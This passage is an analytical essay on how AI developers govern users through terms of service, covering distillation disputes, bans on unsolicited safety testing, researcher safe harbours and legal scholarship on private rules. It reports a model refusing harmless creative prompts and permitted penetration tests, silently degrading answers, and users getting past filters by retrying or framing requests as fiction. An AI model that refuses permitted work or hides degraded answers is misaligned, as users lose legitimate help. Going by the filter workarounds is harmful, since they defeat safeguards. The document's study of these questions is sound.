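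Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June letter to US senators. It said Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That is about 1,200 exchanges per account, compared with about 670 in the earlier case.

In July the US government joined in, accusing Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model to develop its Kimi K3 system (OECD, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model*, 2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of that month (Ruberry, *OpenAI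 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic and measure how much its rivals asked, not how much their models improved. A few thousand well-chosen answers might improve a model more than a million routine ones. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He also noted, correctly, that distillation is common in the industry, but that does not answer the charge that Alibaba used fake accounts.

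Anthropic took its complaint to Congress instead of a court. Even if it won a lawsuit, collecting money from a company in China could be very difficult. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, which left a gap in public law too.

#### The competition objection

Henderson and Lemley object to these clauses even where a court might enforce them. They liken a ban on using a product to build a rival to an agreement between competitors not to compete, which often breaks antitrust law. They also find it hypocritical for developers to claim fair use when they train on the public's writing, but forbid others to train on their own models' output. Fortune (2026) similarly compared Anthropic's February accusations with the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors.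 The comparison is imperfect because that settlement concerned pirated copies of books, not training as such.

The legal part of the objection is less certain than the moral part. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, strongly disfavors agreements that stop people from competing. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that judges should assess such restraints between businesses case by case, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. OpenAI could argue that without the clause, companies would have less reason to spend billions on a model that others can imitate cheaply. A court might find that convincing if customers can choose among several developers, but less so if every leading developer imposes the same ban.

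The breadth of the clause is harder to defend. Gizmodo (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, distinguished in a memo between mass distillation of American models and the small-scale distillation that developers use routinely. OpenAI's clause applies regardless of scale or deception, so it treats the start-up in Chicago the same as an operator of 25,000 fake accounts. Large companies can more easily do without other developers' outputs. Microsoft, for example, advertised a 2026 model as trained "with absolutely zero distillation". The clause is therefore likely to burden small competitors most, although developers are alarmed by copying on an industrial scale.

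### Outside testers

OpenAI's usage policy also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", as it did in October 2025, but does not define those words. The 2026 clause on rival models allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only as an exception to the limits on training. A researcher may therefore need permission to measure how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, though presumably not to measure how well it does arithmetic.

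OpenAI has good reasons to want some control over testing. A person seeking instructions to make a weapon can claim to be testing whether the model would provide them, and the answer is equally dangerous either way. Careless testing can also expose other users' data. But the rule also covers careful, harmless tests, and it lets the company decide who may look for its mistakes.

#### How bans deter research

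A researcher who studies whether a model refuses harmful requests has to send it such requests, which resemble misuse to a classifier. OpenAI tells businesses that if their requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach its high-risk thresholds, OpenAI will return an error and email a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. One doctoral student's project could therefore cause an entire university laboratory to lose access.

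The possibility of a ban can affect research even if bans are rare. Researchers may avoid sensitive subjects, test only models from companies that seem tolerant, or keep quiet about what they find. Those who publish lose the most from a ban because they identify themselves, whereas someone with bad intentions can open another account.

Developers have also threatened legal action. The image-generator company Midjourney once warned in its terms that it would "come find You" if a user's infringement of somebody's intellectual property cost it money. Researchers were then investigating whether such models reproduced copyrighted images, and Midjourney removed the sentence after the researchers objected. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies have threatened researchers over unwelcome results by accusing them of distillation, so the clause on rival models can deter safety research too.

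#### The safe-harbour proposal

In 2024 a group of researchers that included Klyman and Henderson proposed that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith. Software companies have made similar promises to people who look for security flaws. The proposal has two parts:

1. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting a weakness to the company before publishing it.
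2. The technical safe harbour protects their accounts. Because a company could simply label unwelcome research as misuse, the group suggested that independent reviewers should examine suspensions, or that trusted outside bodies such as universities should vet researchers in advance.

For hosted models, the developer's ability to ban accounts probably matters more than its ability to sue. A ban takes effect at once and doesn't require a court's approval, whereas a developer that sued a researcher over its terms would face all the difficulties described above. The threat of a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has also receded, because the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting past a model's safeguards is not the kind of circumvention the Act forbids.

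Unlike users of hosted models, researchers who work with open-weight models have no account to lose. But the terms for Meta's Llama 3.2 forbid users to circumvent or remove its safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. A cautious university lawyer might advise against a project because of that ban alone, even if Meta would probably lose in court.

Some people with bad intentions would claim protection. Registration in advance would prevent much of this, because someone caught misusing a model could not declare it research afterwards. Developers could also exclude the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and handle those through supervised programmes.

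#### What developers have adopted

Developers have mostly chosen to invite testing on their own terms. In August 2024 Anthropic announced a bounty programme that pays invited researchers for reporting weaknesses in its safeguards. OpenAI later started a bounty programme for safety problems and misuse. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a report qualifies only if it concerns a flaw in a current product that an attacker could exploit to cause material harm. The flaw must be consistently reproducible and have a clear remedy, and researchers may target only their own test accounts.

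A company that offers a bounty rewards people for finding faults and presumably solicits their testing, so participants get some of what the 2024 proposal would provide. But the company still decides what counts as a fault, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have let independent reviewers decide whether a banned researcher acted in good faith.

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old girl and asked ChatGPT about self-harm and dieting. Their finding would probably not have qualified for OpenAI's bounty, because no attacker was involved and no single repair would stop a model from sometimes giving a vulnerable child harmful advice. Under the current policy, the group would apparently need OpenAI's permission to repeat the test.

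## What scholarship on private governance says about these regimes

OpenAI decides who may test ChatGPT for safety, and Anthropic decides whether a banned company gets its accounts back. Scholars were arguing about private rules long before chatbots existed. Some found groups whose own rules worked better than the law, while others found companies using contracts and software to gain power over the public that nobody had voted to give them. Their evidence comes from ranches, diamond dealers' clubs and social networks, so parts of each argument don't apply well to AI developers.

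### Ranchers, diamond dealers and stockbrokers

The law professor Robert Ellickson studied how neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with damage by stray cattle. The owner of the cattle was legally liable for the damage in some parts of the county, but usually not in others. According to his paper on the fieldwork, *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), this difference did not change how people used their resources, because legal action cost too much. Neighbours followed their own norm that owners should control their animals, and gossiped about those who didn't.

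Ellickson turned this into a general theory in *Order Without Law* (1991). Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law* summarises it as the claim that close-knit groups tend to develop rules that maximise their members' welfare. A group is close-knit when its members share power widely and can easily find out how others have behaved. A rancher whose cow strays this year may find someone else's cow in his field next year, so he gains from a rule that is fair to both sides. The theory does not predict that these rules will be fair to outsiders. Ellickson noted that 19th-century whalers had efficient rules about who owned a harpooned whale, but those rules did nothing to stop overhunting.

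Chatbot users are not a close-knit group. They do not help write the rules, and each sees only their own ban. In a passage that DBx (2022) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, Ellickson praises informal norms that have "no identifiable author, no apparent date of origin", whereas OpenAI's usage policy has a known author and date. Gossip may still help users with an audience, such as the Argentine company Belo, which got its accounts back soon after its complaint spread on X.

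Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes a more formal private system, the New York Diamond Dealers Club. Its 2,000 members had to take their disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. If a trader did not comply with a judgment within ten working days, the club posted his picture on the wall and notified diamond exchanges around the world.

| | Diamond Dealers Club | OpenAI |
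|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Arbitrators elected by the members | The company's staff and software |
| Who hears an appeal | Five arbitrators who did not hear the case | The company, with no promise of a new reviewer |
| Deadline for a decision | Ten days after the hearing | None |
| Reasons given | None | Sometimes a category of violation |

Arbitrators at the New York Diamond Dealers Club gave no reasons for their decisions, and AI developers are often criticized for the same practice. Bernstein explains that the club meant to stop losing parties from complaining of bias or weak evidence. Dealers could accept unexplained decisions more easily than a ChatGPT user can, because they had elected the arbitrators and knew the customs of the trade.

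In "Opting Out of the Legal System", a study of the New York Diamond Dealers Club, Lisa Bernstein concludes that a private regime survives only if its members do better under it than under the law. This suggests that unhappy members can leave, but leaving the club was expensive because about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a member's hands. Elections and the dealers' need for a good reputation probably did more to keep the system fair than the threat that members would leave.

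The economist Edward Stringham extended the argument to ordinary companies in *Private Governance* (2015). He describes how London stockbrokers met in coffee houses and shut out traders who defaulted. He also describes how PayPal wrote its own fraud-detection software because the police could do little about fraudsters abroad. In his view, a company that sells access to a market has a reason to write good rules, since customers will leave if the rules are too lax or too strict.

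PayPal's experience closely resembles Anthropic's efforts against resellers. Courts are little help against an anonymous operator of 20,000 fake accounts, and Anthropic bears the loss itself, so it has a strong reason to detect such accounts well. It has much less reason to avoid mistaken bans. When it wrongly bans a subscriber, it loses a monthly fee, while the subscriber may lose a job that depended on the account. Stringham would answer that such customers can go to a competitor. They can do so more easily than a diamond dealer could leave the club or a Facebook user could leave the site her friends use. But few people compare appeal procedures before choosing a chatbot, and the victims in Tumbler Ridge were not customers who could switch.

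### Rights that the fine print removes

Margaret Jane Radin, a law professor, denied that standard contracts are voluntary rules. In *Boilerplate* (2013), she described two kinds of damage they do. Treating an unread form as consent weakens the idea of agreement that justifies enforcing contracts. And a company that uses one form to cancel the same legal right for millions of people replaces a legislature's rules with its own. Radin would judge a clause by the importance of the right it cancels, the quality of the consent and the number of people who lose the right.

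OpenAI's terms for American consumers do badly on all three tests. They take away jury trials and class actions from everyone who does not opt out within 30 days, which affects a very large number of people.

Her argument applies to only part of a usage policy. Nobody has a legal right to make Claude write erotica, so Anthropic deletes no right by forbidding it. But some rules do take away freedoms that public law leaves open, such as studying how a product works or reusing text that nobody owns. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) compared the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 6, 2025. All except DeepSeek's prohibited users from training models on the output, and made no exception for hobbyists. All except Google's explicitly prohibited reverse engineering.

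Defenders of standard contracts reply that a few careful readers can keep a company's terms fair for everyone else, but such readers seem to be very rare. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in 1,000 opened the licence. Journalists and researchers may scrutinise the terms instead. In 2025, posts about OpenAI's clause on licensed advice went viral, and the next version was clearer, though the company has not said whether the posts were the reason.

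### Regulation by software

Lawrence Lessig, in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and what he called architecture, the way people have built the world. A speed limit and a speed bump both slow traffic, but the bump also slows drivers who don't know the limit. Software is the internet's architecture, and its designers can change it far more easily than an engineer can move a road.

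Lessig worried in particular that governments would regulate through code and avoid the blame. For example, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and lifted them after Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier. When a programmer's harmless debugging request then went to a weaker model, the programmer saw only a company's filter and not the government's role. Anthropic explained publicly what had happened, but no rule required it to.

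Lessig also thought that people should be able to see the rules that code enforces. By that standard, degrading answers about AI development without telling the user, as Fable 5 reportedly did at first, is worse than an open refusal. Anthropic's later practice of labelling the substitute model answers most of this objection. His argument leaves open how much a developer should reveal about a filter that protects against biological weapons, since a full description would help people get around it.

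### Companies as governors

Kate Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018) draws on interviews with people who had helped build the moderation systems of large social networks. She found that these companies had moved from vague standards to detailed internal rules, which trained staff applied somewhat as judges apply law. The companies wanted to respect free speech and behave responsibly, but they also needed to keep their users. Governments, news coverage and campaign groups could lead them to change a rule.

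AI developers have followed a similar path. Anthropic's biology classifiers, for example, are based on a detailed private rulebook. Developers also respond to outside pressure. Anthropic narrowed its ban on political content after users complained, and OpenAI, within two days of meeting Canadian ministers, promised the country new safeguards. Klonick's account is less helpful for understanding mistaken bans, because a company can respond to its most visible critics and still treat ordinary users badly.

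Nicolas Suzor, in *Digital Constitutionalism* (2018), proposed judging platforms by rule-of-law values, asking whether users consent to the rules, whether the rules are clear, stable and equally applied, and whether enforcement is fair. He found that the terms of 14 social networks did poorly, largely because contract law lets a company reserve almost unlimited discretion. Anthropic's right to act on suspicion alone would fail his test for the same reason.

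Companies can object that the rule of law is meant to restrain governments, which can imprison people, and that losing a chatbot account matters much less. That is a good reason to require less procedure, but it doesn't justify refusing to name the rule a user broke, since naming it takes a developer almost no effort.

### Appeals in a mass system

The diamond club received about 150 complaints a year, while Anthropic received that many appeals in under two hours in early 2026. Evelyn Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) explains why this difference in scale matters. She argues that most of a platform's decisions result from software, staffing and priorities that it set in advance, so correcting one decision leaves the cause in place, and most people never appeal. In her view, critics ask for more and better appeals because they picture moderation as a series of small trials.

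OpenAI restored accounts in bulk after its mistake of June 5, 2026, without requiring each user to win an appeal, which supports her argument.

Douek would rather regulate the system as a whole. Her proposals include separating the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or relations with governments. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege the kind of failure this separation is meant to prevent. They say leaders worried about OpenAI's valuation overruled investigators who wanted to call the police, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, better appeals for banned users would have made no difference.

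Her argument is weaker as a reason to neglect appeals. Losing an account can mean losing years of work, which is far worse than losing a post, and a high overall accuracy rate does not help a user who was banned by mistake. A developer can also learn where its system is failing by looking for patterns in appeals.

### Whether the rules are the company's own speech

Developers could answer all these critics by saying that they are entitled to set their own rules. Social networks made a constitutional version of this argument against 2021 Florida and Texas laws that limited how they could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws might cover. But a majority explained that a company makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges posts for a feed by its own standards,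 and that the First Amendment protects those choices. A state may not override them, the majority said, to create what it considers a better balance of opinions.

A developer may have an even stronger claim over what its model writes. If a state ordered Anthropic to let Claude produce erotica, it would be dictating the content of Anthropic's own product. Account bans are harder to defend on this ground. A private chat has no audience, so closing the account does not shape anything the public reads, and a ban based on where the user lives expresses no opinion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wondered, in a separate opinion, whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to a language model.

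The Florida and Texas laws also required companies to explain removals to users. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether that requirement unduly burdens the companies' expression. An American law that made developers name the rule behind each ban might therefore survive even if a law that rewrote the rules would not.

### Developers in the position of platforms

Scholars of social networks were describing companies that publish other people's words, but AI developers have adopted much of the same legal position. In *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) examined the terms of 13 services between January and March 2023, including ChatGPT, Baidu's Ernie Bot and the image generator Midjourney. Nearly all gave users the rights in the output. Ten also made the user responsible if the output infringed copyright,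 and the researchers recorded no answer for the other three. None of the companies acknowledged in its terms that the way it had trained its model might cause an infringement.

Most of the services moderated content, and many had procedures for removing infringing material on request, as social networks do. Midjourney warned people who broke its rules, "We are not a democracy."

Edwards and colleagues call this pattern the "platformisation paradigm". Developers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, leaving users with the risk while keeping the profit and control. Legislators had protected early internet platforms because these companies had not written the millions of posts they stored and could not check them all. The researchers argue that AI developers do not deserve the same protection, because their models produce the content.

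The terms make users responsible for what the model writes, though users have little control over it. In all six services that Pandit and colleagues studied, the user alone had to ensure that outputs followed the rules, and a violation could end the contract. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed a person whose companion on the app Nomi.AI spontaneously developed a sexual fetish. Neither the support team nor advice from Reddit helped the user stop it, and the user deleted the companion after two or three weeks. If this had happened on one of the six services, its terms would have held the user responsible.

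The privacy of chatbot conversations also affects how developers can justify their rules. A social network can say that it removes a post to protect the people who would otherwise see it. Only the user sees a chatbot's answer, so the developer has to justify blocking it by what the user might do next. That justification is very strong for help with a pathogen but weak for a dark short story. Enforcement is more intrusive too, because the company has to inspect conversations that people consider private.

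Edwards and colleagues also concluded that foundation models as such fall outside the EU's Digital Services Act, and called for an amendment to include them. They considered a proposal by the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila to treat chatbots as search engines, but objected that people rarely use image or code generators to search. The European Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The objection still holds for image generators like Midjourney, whose users may need the Act's protection just as much.

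### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of King Rex, who tries to make laws and fails in eight ways. Each failure corresponds to a requirement that rules must meet if people are to live by them. Fuller accepted that clubs, churches and trade associations can have legal systems of their own, so it is reasonable to apply these requirements to a company.

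| Requirement | How far met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are general | Mostly | One policy covers ordinary users, but OpenAI can exempt chosen partners |
| They are public | Partly | Anyone can read the policies, but much of what guides the filters is private |
| They apply to the future | Mostly | Major revisions come with about a month's notice |
| They are clear | Partly | OpenAI does not define a professional's "appropriate involvement" |
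| They do not contradict one another | Partly | Alibaba's policy forbids uses of Qwen that its licence allows |
| People can obey them | Partly | Users answer for outputs they cannot fully control |
| They are fairly stable | Partly | OpenAI has recorded 14 revisions since 2021, and filters change more often |
| Officials apply them as written | Poorly | OpenAI suspended users by mistake, and Anthropic's filter blocks penetration tests that its policy permits |

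Fuller thought that a complete failure on any one point would mean there was no legal system, while partial failures were a matter of degree. Most of the entries are partial failures that many statutes share. Clarity would be easy to improve with a short table of penalties, since Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six services they studied explained which violations lead to suspension and which to termination.

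The last requirement matters most for users, since a good rule doesn't help someone whom the company punishes for something else. Filters provide the clearest examples. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests how well models help design interactive stories, reports that Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content". Some prompts worked when the researchers tried them again, and others only when they added that the content was fictional. A user in that position learns how to phrase a request to get past the filter rather than how to follow the rule.

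Fuller described law as a kind of bargain in which citizens obey the rules and officials promise to judge them by those same rules. Under that bargain, the Russians abroad who say they lost Claude accounts after uploading their passports would have a strong complaint. If their reports are accurate, they lived in supported countries and did what Anthropic asked.

### Rules without a public author

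A company could meet all eight requirements and still have no right to govern. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls formal virtues, such as having clear, public and stable rules, "thin legality". Thick legality also requires that a political community wrote the rules, can follow the reasons for them and can challenge them. A good appeals process may improve how a company uses its power without justifying that power.

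Thin legality, meaning legal form without rights or independent courts, can mislead people. Abiri cites research in China which found that legal form alone made people see policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate. Respectful and neutral treatment had a larger effect than legal form did. A developer could therefore gain a lot of trust from a well-designed rulebook and changelog without accepting any limit on what it may do.

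Under a proposal for "public constitutional AI", a public body would adopt the rules for an important model, publish its reasons and revise the rules through a public procedure. Representative groups of citizens could deliberate on drafts. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic give notice of major revisions but publish no drafts for comment.

One difficulty with public authorship is choosing which public should decide. ChatGPT has users in most countries, and Abiri concedes that a single worldwide settlement would rarely win recognition, so he suggests a common base with local additions. Governments also have interests of their own. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limit on mass surveillance of Americans, and Baidu's and DeepSeek's bans on "subverting state power" reflect Chinese government guidance. Public authorship is safest when a legislature and courts can check the rules, and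 least convincing when an executive agency writes them for its own benefit.

### How users judge the rules

In November 2025 Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or confidants. Some used specialised apps and others general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of what they wanted was moderate. They generally accepted intervention when someone was suicidal, and several supported age limits. They objected to filters that changed a companion's whole personality and to companies that ignored complaints.

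Labelling filtered answers shows users that a filter has intervened, as Lessig would want, but it can also make them feel accused. One user described how ChatGPT switched to a safety mode after the user mentioned a feeling, changing its tone and displaying a blue badge. "It feels like a punishment", the user said, adding that OpenAI had not answered a formal disability complaint after more than a month. Another user preferred Gemini's fixed warning banners, which showed everyone the same caution and did not change the conversation.

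A third user found that pressing "retry" about five times often produced a forbidden answer, and concluded that the companies only wanted to look strict. The developers' filters may just be imperfect, but inconsistent enforcement makes that hard for a user to believe.

The researchers recruited on Reddit forums for people with AI companions, so they heard from committed users and missed most of those who had left in anger. Still, *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) found a similar attitude in comments about OpenAI's video generator Sora. Many commenters objected to rules that kept changing, unexplained blocks and the lack of an appeal, rather than to moderation itself.

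The wording of a rule can also affect whether people are honest about what they do. Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Wording Matters*, collected the AI policies of 101 American universities and interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers about nine common rules. A rule that called passing off AI text as one's own "academic dishonesty" could make students hide their use of AI, because they feared scrutiny. A rule that made students accountable for errors and bias in the text could encourage them to disclose it. These are university rules, applied by teachers rather than classifiers. But Anthropic's ban on submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution resembles the accusatory rule, and a developer that wants users to report their own mistakes might do better with a rule that stresses accountability.

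*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found in experiments that people much preferred a partial answer, with general information but no usable detail, to an outright refusal. Developers can therefore make a strict rule easier to accept, without loosening it, by changing how the model refuses.

### A few rulebooks for the world

If a few companies decide what hundreds of millions of people may ask and write, their moral views could crowd out others. There is some evidence of convergence. Edwards and colleagues kept finding similar clauses across countries and across large and small companies, where they had expected differences. They suspect that small companies copied the clauses from social networks. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested how models handle books that people have tried to remove from American libraries, and found the same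 pattern in Western and Chinese models, which the researchers interpret as a shared approach to design. But a Chinese developer can easily treat an American library dispute neutrally, and the same models may differ far more on Chinese politics.

Convergence would matter more if models influenced what people think is right. *Let Them Down Easy!* found that how a model responded to a request strongly predicted whether users considered the response ethically appropriate, even after accounting for why they had asked. A judgement made just after reading an answer may not last, so this is only weak evidence that a strict model makes its users stricter.

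Developers' rules still differ widely, as Klyman's comparison showed in 2024. Anthropic bans erotic chats, while xAI sells companions designed for sexually explicit themes, so someone who finds one company too strict about sexual content can try another. Users notice such differences. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a survey in which 26 of the 170 people who named a frustration with chatbots complained of censorship, disproportionately by ChatGPT and Claude.

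Switching is less useful when the user has built something that does not transfer. In April 2026 China issued rules for services that simulate emotional relationships, and several companies then restricted or shut down the companions that users had created. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 89 posts about this on the social network RedNote, along with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Many users tried to move their companions elsewhere, but saved conversations did not always restore the same personality. Running a model at home gave users more control, if they had the equipment and the skill.

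The same episode shows that companies can apply one law quite differently. Some services made adjustments and kept operating, and users pointed to them as proof that the closures had been a choice. Others replied that the services had different functions and safeguards. They could hardly have had that argument without several providers to compare.

Users can have less choice than the number of brands suggests. A small business may offer a chatbot under its own name that runs on Claude or ChatGPT, and its users are then subject to Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules as well as the business's own. Ten such products could all fall under just two developers' usage policies.

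Uniform rules do little harm where almost everyone agrees, as on child abuse material, and are most troubling where the law varies because people disagree. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women valued chatbots for sexual and reproductive health information, but some feared that companies would censor answers about abortion and contraception in certain states. The study does not report actual censorship. A developer that bans help with illegal activities has to decide how to treat a question about abortion from a woman in Texas, where abortion is almost entirely banned, and the same question from a woman in New York, where it is legal. Applying the strictest state's law everywhere would take away information that voters elsewhere had chosen to allow.
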